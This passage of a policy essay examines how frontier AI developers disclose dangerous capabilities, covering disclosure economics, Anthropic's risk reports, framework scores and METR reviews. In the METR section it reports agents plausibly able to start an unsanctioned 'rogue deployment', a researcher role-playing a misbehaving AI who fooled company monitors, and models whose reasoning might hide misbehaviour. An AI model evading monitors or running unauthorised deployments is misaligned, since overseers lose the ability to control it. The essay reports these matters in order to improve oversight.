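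Ding chose these numbers for illustration, so the direction of the effects matters more than their size. There is little evidence from real companies. Ding says public records can't establish whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI did report starting work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but it was responding to news of progress rather than to a safety warning.

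### Why staying silent can backfire

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will disclose more than these motives suggest. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, and Dranove and Jin review it in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010). If buyers know that a seller could prove how good its product is, they will assume that a seller who doesn't has the worst product. Every seller except the worst then has a reason to disclose. Economists call this "unravelling".

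Suppose four developers have models with these chances of causing a serious accident in a given year: 1% for developer A, 6% for B, 8% for C and 9% for D. Each knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders know the four figures but not which developer each belongs to. If nobody discloses, outsiders assume each developer's risk is the average, 6%. This benefits C and D, which look safer than they are, and makes no difference to B, but A looks six times as dangerous as it is.

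| Already disclosed | Outsiders' estimate for each silent developer | Next to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6% | A, whose risk is 1% |
| A | 7.7% | B, whose risk is 6% |
| A and B | 8.5% | C, whose risk is 8% |
| A, B and C | 9% | Nobody, since outsiders can work out D's figure |

After A discloses, C is still better off silent, because outsiders estimate its figure at 7.7% when the true figure is 8%. C discloses only after B's disclosure raises that estimate to 8.5%. By the end, outsiders know all four figures, so a law requiring disclosure would have added costs but no information.

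The result changes if disclosing hurts the developer. Suppose it hurts as much as looking one percentage point riskier. A still discloses because doing so lowers its estimated risk by five points, and B discloses because its estimate falls by 1.7 points. C doesn't disclose because its estimate would fall by only half a point. The two riskiest developers therefore stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Dranove and Jin credit this refinement to Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1980 and Boyan Jovanovic in 1982.

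In 1985, Ronald Dye identified another reason a company might stay silent: outsiders may not know whether it has any information to disclose. If disclosure is again free, but each developer has only an even chance of having tested its model and outsiders can't tell which ones have, there are eight equally likely cases, a tested and an untested one for each risk level. If developers with a proven risk of 1% or 6% disclose, the silent ones fall into the six remaining cases. The four untested cases average 6%, and adding the tested ones at 8% and 9% raises the average to about 6.8%. A developer that has tested its model and found a risk of 8% or 9% can therefore stay silent and pass for safer than it is, so the unravelling stops.

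### Do the conditions hold for capability thresholds?

The unravelling argument requires claims that outsiders can verify. It is generally easier to prove that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. Anthropic could point to flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but a developer whose model fails a weapons test has shown only that the model failed that test. Ding builds the same asymmetry into his model, where a laboratory without a dangerous finding has nothing it can certify. This is a serious problem for unravelling, which has to start with the safest developer proving that it is safe.

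Published tests may not show whether a model has reached a company's threshold, either. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) quotes an independent analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's published tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell. In the same article, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Developers also set their own thresholds, so they don't share the single, well-defined measure of quality that Dranove and Jin list among the assumptions behind unravelling.

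A company can announce in one sentence whether a model has reached a threshold, but the evidence an expert would need to check that claim may require a long trial, careful redaction and some loss of secrecy. These burdens are probably greater for more dangerous models, since a developer has little to redact if its model can't explain a difficult laboratory step. Outsiders also don't know how large the burdens are for any given company, so they can't be sure that a silent one is hiding something bad.

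*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) presents a model in which uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can lead firms to publish unfavourable news systematically. Developers sometimes publish such news, as OpenAI did when it placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, but advertising value is an equally plausible explanation in that case.

The argument also requires outsiders to know that the information exists. For a major released model, they can usually, but not always, assume that the developer ran some tests. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and according to Transformer it was unclear in the meantime whether Google had done any safety testing. This is close to Dye's case, and the delay did Google no obvious harm. If a model is unreleased, outsiders may not know it exists, so they can hardly think worse of a company for saying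 nothing about it.

A legal duty to publish test results would not entirely solve Dye's problem, because a company could respond by testing less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose whatever it found. A disclosure law for AI may therefore have to require the tests too.

Finally, someone has to penalise a company that stays silent. In an ordinary market, buyers do this because they suffer if the product is bad. But a firm that pays to use a model for programming is no more exposed than anyone else if a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon. The potential victims are mostly not customers, so the pressure has to come from recruits, journalists and governments. Buyers may fail to penalise silence even when their own safety is at stake. Dranove and Jin suggest that hospitals can avoid a penalty for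 not publishing their quality scores because patients stubbornly believe that their own doctors are above average.

They also discuss cigarettes. Some were less harmful than others, but all the makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm because doing so would have put people off cigarettes altogether. AI developers could have the same reason to keep quiet about dangers that all their models share.

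A disclosure mandate is not always worth its cost. Jovanovic found that forcing everyone to disclose is wasteful when expense is the only reason for silence. Expense is clearly not the only reason companies stay silent about capability thresholds. The case for a legal duty is strongest for models used only inside the company, because that is where companies face the least pressure to disclose voluntarily.

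### A proposal for confidential reporting

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a reporting system that would send different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of current and planned training runs and of how people use the models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive risk assessments, evidence of dangerous capabilities, reports of accidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, which was meant to give them a reason to join.

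The design addresses several motives for silence. Commercial plans would go only to officials, and every recipient would need strong information security, which lowers the risk of helping attackers. In return, developers would learn from each other's failures. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that the categories overlap, since a technique for controlling a model's behaviour may also make it more useful. They also warned that governments would need time and talent to build the expertise to use what they received.

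Ding's results support the confidential reporting in this design but count against sharing the reports with other developers. In the numerical example, when a confidential route is added alongside public warnings, the share of warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%. Laboratories that are ahead then report 31% of their dangerous findings instead of 18%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. But the benefit depends on the rival not seeing the confidential reports. Kolt and colleagues would share evidence of dangerous capabilities with every participating developer, so a laboratory worried that a rival would speed up would still have a reason to withhold its findings.

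Some of the proposal's measures involving government have since become law. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both provide for large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Kwon and Casper object that the summaries omit the underlying test data and that officials cannot independently check them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that such reports cover what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. The paper accepts that more openness about automated research could intensify competition between developers, but considers the risk small and worth taking for the gain in oversight.

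Another way to close the gap is to embed outside evaluators in the company. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November 2026. They are meant to have access similar to an employee's, so they could examine an unreleased model and its test records directly, without waiting for the company's summary. Anthropic offered this access voluntarily, and Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators.

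## What company policies and reports reveal

When publication is voluntary, the company decides how often to publish, which models to include and what to leave out. Anthropic has set itself unusually specific rules for these decisions, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave more of them open.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and activities on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It covers every model publicly available on that date, but only some internal models. Anthropic includes an internal model if it has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either by automating research or by pursuing unintended goals in a position where it could do great damage. At a minimum, this includes any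 model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

These rules allow some long gaps. If Anthropic published a report on 1 August with a coverage date of 2 July, and staff began using a new model on 3 July, the next report might not appear until 1 February. To shorten the wait, a second rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any the company has publicly analysed. However, the 30 days run from that determination, not from the day staff started using the model.

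Neither rule covers an internal model that has become much better only at designing biological weapons. This omission is understandable because outsiders can't use the model, but someone who stole its weights could.

An Anthropic report must give the test results for each model it covers, describe the safeguards and discuss how well they work. For each type of threat, Anthropic estimates the remaining risk and discusses whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

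Anthropic must also report any noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report, any safety goals it missed, and whether its decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. This could reveal more than the description of current safeguards, because a company can describe an impressive monitoring system in one report and quietly switch part of it off before the next.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic uses this argument at all when it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish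 what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'.

Anthropic may redact a report for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from the public and protecting someone's privacy. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason for each one. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it.

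### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic says it is working towards regular external review of its risk reports. It only has to obtain a review when a report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated research threshold and, in its public version, omits so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with the company's conclusions.

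Biological weapons don't count towards the first condition. Anthropic could conclude that a model was capable of helping a team design a pandemic agent, redact all the evidence and still not have to send the report to a reviewer, provided the model was below the automated research threshold. This gap is strange, since biology is where Anthropic would have the best reasons to redact and the public would most need someone else to check the evidence.

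Management does not fully control the second condition, because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any risk report, even if the two conditions don't hold. But the trust can ask for the review to be private, and the public would then learn nothing from it.

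Anthropic chooses the reviewer, subject to the trust's approval. Reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead, and must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, reputation and success. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also cannot be close relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

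In a full review, at least one reviewer sees each section. Anthropic may redact material only where the law prohibits disclosure or sharing it would endanger the company's legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the evidence and reasoning, states any disagreements and judges whether the redactions are reasonable. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

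### What other companies promise

OpenAI publishes reports when it launches a model rather than on a fixed schedule. In 2025, the technology outlet The Decoder reported that the company planned to release its two types of report, on capabilities and on safeguards, with each new launch. In the GPT-5.6 system card, for example, OpenAI said it was treating all three versions of the model as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none reached High in AI self-improvement. Readers learn the determination for each category on launch day, sooner than they would from a report every few months. But if OpenAI used a model internally for nine months before launching it, the public might hear nothing during that time.

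OpenAI's framework promises publication for major deployments, but the company has voluntarily disclosed more. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced OpenAI's August conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities the day after the company reached it, while the model was still unreleased.

The framework also gives little detail on how OpenAI tests its models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that readers have to look in the system cards for the evaluations. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match the legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

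Google DeepMind makes weaker promises about outside involvement. It says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when that is. The process described in Google DeepMind (2025) ends with an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable, which the company makes itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the April 2026 additions but calls the new governance section "thin" and finds limited external accountability. Version 3.1 was the first version of the framework that the company published without a press release.

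Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have published policies too. Under the framework Meta published in February 2025, a model reached a dangerous level only if it enabled an attack that would otherwise have been impossible, so a model that gave attackers the same help as a rival's existing model would not count. In August 2025, xAI instead set numerical limits. One was that a model should be dishonest less than half the time on a public test called MASK. Anyone can check that limit, but it is very undemanding.

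Zhipu, a Beijing developer, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 along with Meta and xAI. In December 2025, METR listed the policies of twelve companies, which did not include Zhipu or any other developer from mainland China.

### Scoring the policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They work at or with SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion, with a quotation and an explanation for each score.

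Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would have scored 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
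| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero for looking for new kinds of danger. They planned for known categories, such as biological weapons and hacking, but had no process for noticing others. They also offered little against loss of control over an AI system beyond descriptions of research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that last criterion because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer.

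All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the clearest example of how a company loses marks. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the greatest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Instead, they found words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

Anthropic's current policy, which is newer than the study, has the same weakness. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm with a model's help. If a model raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, this wording would allow one person to call the increase significant because the risk had doubled and another to call it insignificant because the risk was still small.

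A policy that scored well might state that the company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone kill a thousand people. The company would then need a measurable warning sign, a measurable standard for its safeguards, and an argument that meeting the standard keeps the risk within the limit. If 20 groups a year would try such an attack with the model, and each would have a 1% chance of success without any filters, there would be an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year. To reduce that to 0.0001, the filters would have to stop all but one in 2,000 attempts, and an outsider could ask for evidence that they did.

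Nobody knows whether 20 is the right number, though. If it were 200, the filters would have to stop all but one in 20,000. Aviation regulators can count flights and crashes, but AI companies have no comparable record of attacks, so a precise limit could lead readers to believe wrongly that the company knows how close it is to that limit. A stated limit would still help outsiders, because they would see if the company later raised it tenfold, but they can't see a company change its mind about what "acceptable" means.

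The governance criteria transfer much more easily from older industries. A company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any new science. Governance is also where the typical company was furthest behind the best practice of its peers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they point out that other industries learned their safety practices from accidents, and that some AI accidents could be irreversible. This is a good reason to expect more advance planning, even if companies can't yet provide all the numbers.

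The scores cover only what companies had written down, so a company that ignored its own excellent policy would outscore a careful one that wrote little. They also mainly measure whether a commitment is present, rather than how good it is. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced two months later. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the policies might be better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account, partly because companies so often promise only what they "may consider" doing.

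The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on a wider range of conduct in its *AI Safety Index*. An edition that Stelling and colleagues describe had 33 indicators in six areas. No company scored above a C+ in the December 2025 edition.

Neither exercise shows whether the policies make anyone safer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that evidence of how well such practices work in the real world was still limited.

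### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of external review. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour and the evidence behind an earlier threshold determination. METR interviewed key employees, asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

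METR agreed that the risk was low and thought the redactions were justified. The redactions covered details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered the data. One concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic difference in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, a step METR considered important to the argument. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, but it did not publish the estimate.

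An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The final version listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the report, but they also meant that readers saw a better argument than the one Anthropic had originally made.

In 2026, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of two Anthropic documents. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version that it received on 3 March. In May, it did the same for the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and recommended that people read the review of the original.

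The May review is the most critical of the three. Anthropic had argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any of its weaker models was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence.

One of METR's main objections was to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. This would hardly matter in a large survey, but if nine out of ten people say no and the tenth leaves the question blank, reporting ten noes hides the possibility that one in ten would have said yes.

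METR also had a more fundamental objection, which was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether the model could fully automate research. AI could speed up research substantially before then, and the speed-up could itself add to the danger. METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR agreed with Anthropic largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and there were no public reports of the model automating any major field of research. The lack of public reports counted as evidence only because Anthropic had released the model months earlier. A reviewer of an unreleased model would have to depend much more on the company's own evidence, which METR found insufficient in this case.

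Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, so the company's current rules would not have required a review. Without a review, the public would not have known about the missing answer.

### Looking inside four companies

In early 2026, METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it test their most capable internal models for a broader assessment. It published the results in May as its first *Frontier Risk Report*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared non-public information about how they used these models. The assessment concerned the companies as a whole and did not depend on a model launch, so METR could repeat it periodically.

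METR asked whether AI agents could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in use inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going through a serious company effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

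Outsiders rarely see much of the evidence that METR received. Companies privately reported incidents to METR, explained how they monitored their agents and stated that they had not deliberately trained the models' written reasoning to look legible. The last statement matters because monitors read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a model trained to produce reassuring text might hide what it was doing.

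A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. Because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors as the researcher had.

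The access came with conditions. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, helped negotiate agreements for the project. METR explained in its announcement that it first wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it released. So the public learned about the weak monitors at Anthropic but cannot tell what a company might have held back.

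An earlier project provides evidence of how this kind of control works in practice. METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its thresholds, and wanted to compare a draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to show how the company had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR removed it, disclosed the removal, and stated that the edit had not changed its conclusions, but readers lost a detail about the thresholds the review was meant to help them understand.

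METR has some protection against this kind of pressure because it is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing any conflicts of interest it can't avoid. However, it still needs companies to give it access. The four companies that took part did so voluntarily, and xAI was not among them.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as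 deception.

The four organisations have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before talking substantively. An employee who doubts a threshold determination might reasonably decide not to contact the assessors.

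OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for running the programme at all and for its choice of assessors, but argued that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is sensible for a flaw in a filter, because publishing first would help attackers. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that OpenAI has misjudged whether a model meets a threshold, since attackers gain little from knowing that and the public would want to know before the model's release.

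## Whether a company can be held to its own policy

How enforceable a promise is depends on who can change it, who would notice if it were broken, who could act on that, and what the party that broke it would lose. A mortgage is highly enforceable by all four measures. The borrower can't rewrite the terms alone, the bank soon notices a missed payment and can go to court, and the borrower may lose the house.

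A scaling policy is a weak constraint on the company that wrote it. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can change any promise if its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change and its board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No outsider has to agree, and the company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Employees are most likely to notice a breach, and management and the board decide what to do about it. The policy sets no penalty, so the main consequence of a breach is embarrassment, unless a court or regulator finds a reason to step in.

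### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than it could provide immediately. It could first try a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until its security was strong enough.

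A footnote weakened all this. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund note that the original 2023 policy had allowed such loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of the policy.

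Version 3.0 dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do collectively. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose that in a given year Anthropic's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful rival's have a 3% chance, or about 4% in total. A pause would remove Anthropic's 1%. If the rival then took Anthropic's customers, moved faster and its risk rose to 5%, the pause would have made the world more dangerous. If the rival's risk rose only to 3.5%, the pause would have helped. The reasoning holds, but it depends on a guess about how rivals would react, and the company making the guess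 loses money if it pauses.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show whether models had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND describes the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the intent of the policy.

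### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of scaling policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he defends the change more enthusiastically than the company did. He says he never wanted careful companies to slow down alone, and that he was mainly correcting design flaws in the old policy.

The flaw that matters most for disclosure is the pressure the policy put on threshold determinations. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing or nearly pausing. Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare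 our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he expects honest risk reports to be easier to write when the company has not attached such heavy consequences to its conclusions.

This is a good argument against having a company both make the determination and bear its full consequences. Anthropic responded by reducing the consequences. It could instead have let someone else make the determination, which would have kept the consequences and removed much of the pressure.

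Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. He expects a long period in which a developer can't show that its models are safe or convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that stopped work during that period would look deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky believes the old policy worked best when its goals were hard but achievable. Anthropic built strong filters against weapons requests because the policy made this a shared goal for teams that would otherwise have had other priorities. The new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on, is meant to create the same pressure. Anthropic no longer promises to delay a model if it misses a goal. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will still be a strong incentive, though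 he admits this is an open question.

### How others received it

Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity rather than for GovAI, their research centre, disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the last, partly because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

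They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one in breach of a pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a report in which the company admits high risk but justifies the release will not cause the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They suggested that Anthropic could have made some promises that were easy to keep and did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

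The harshest critics were people who had taken the pledge literally. One of them wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he objected that no company could secure its weights against state-backed hackers in time, employees told him that Anthropic was on track to do it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing.

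Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to support the company. He credits the company for announcing the change before it had to act on the old policy, and doesn't think it should have paused merely because it had said it would. But he regards public anger as how people enforce such a promise. Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening as dishonourable, but Mowshowitz thinks that reaction gave the promise its force. Mowshowitz now treats all of Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent.

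The critics are right about how the promise was presented, but Anthropic did not breach the policy by rewriting it, because the policy had always allowed the board to change it. Outsiders had no procedure for objecting, and they had little time to object because Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change inside the company for a year.

Anthropic lost some trust but kept developing models. *The Wall Street Journal* described it as dialling back its safety commitments, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it had dropped its pledge. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but the clarification does not require it to.

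### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy still contains some promises to delay its models, but they apply only when its competitors are in a certain position. Appendix A of version 3.4 describes three such scenarios, two of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

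Anthropic could rarely know that this condition held. It would need evidence about models its competitors had not announced, including ones still in training. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, and a competitor could withhold a model without telling anyone. The promised delay also can't last longer than Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed a year to make a model safe, its promise would cover at most three months of delay.

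**Competitors have strong safety measures.** This case applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can judge, and delay its own work until it does.

This condition would be even harder to establish, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. One careless or secretive company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 24% chance of getting it about all four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

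Under "general upleveling," if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it for about the same effort or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

Anthropic could often know this, since companies publish papers about their safeguards and staff at different companies talk to each other. But this promise is the weakest of the three, because Anthropic says it will not necessarily delay anything while it catches up.

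Most likely, several companies will be close together and at least one will have weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic then has no duty to delay under any of the scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. Outsiders would find it very hard to challenge that judgment because they know even less about the competitors. Karnofsky says this part of the policy is meant to signal intentions and was not an ambitious attempt to solve the coordination problem. He thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

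Better disclosure would strengthen these promises. If every frontier developer had to report its internal models' capabilities and the evidence for its safeguards, Anthropic could find out much more often whether it was in the lead or whether its competitors were careful, and it would have a harder time claiming that it couldn't tell.

### Rivals in OpenAI's and Meta's policies

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

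OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old footnote but has more conditions. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI's normal requirements still apply, because they stay in force until it has confirmed that a rival has been careless. Anthropic's promises to delay in Appendix A would not apply in that situation, because they take effect only once it has evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals have been careful. OpenAI's condition is also easier to check, because it concerns a release, which outsiders can see.

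A requirement that safeguards be better than a careless rival's is, on its own, easy to meet. If the rival's filters stopped half of all weapons requests and OpenAI's stopped 99%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still meet it. Only OpenAI's own judgment about the overall risk would prevent this.

Meta's 2025 framework needed no such exception, because a model reached its "Critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack (quoted in Ayobami, 2025, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). If a rival's model already gave the same help, Meta would not have had to lower any requirement or announce anything, so outsiders would have been much less likely to notice than under OpenAI's clause. In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with a version that its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "significantly updated and more rigorous".

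Ayobami was already worried by the footnote in Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it. He argues that competing companies should never have the discretion to abandon vital safeguards, and that governments should set common thresholds and fix in advance what a company must do at each one. This would address the collective-action problem, since a company that paused would know that its rivals had to pause at the same threshold. However, it would not bind developers in countries without such rules.

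### Checks inside the company

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are the most powerful internal check on Anthropic's management, because either can block a risk report that relies heavily on the danger from competitors. However, management and the board could remove the requirement that the trust approve such reports, and they would only have to consult the trust first.

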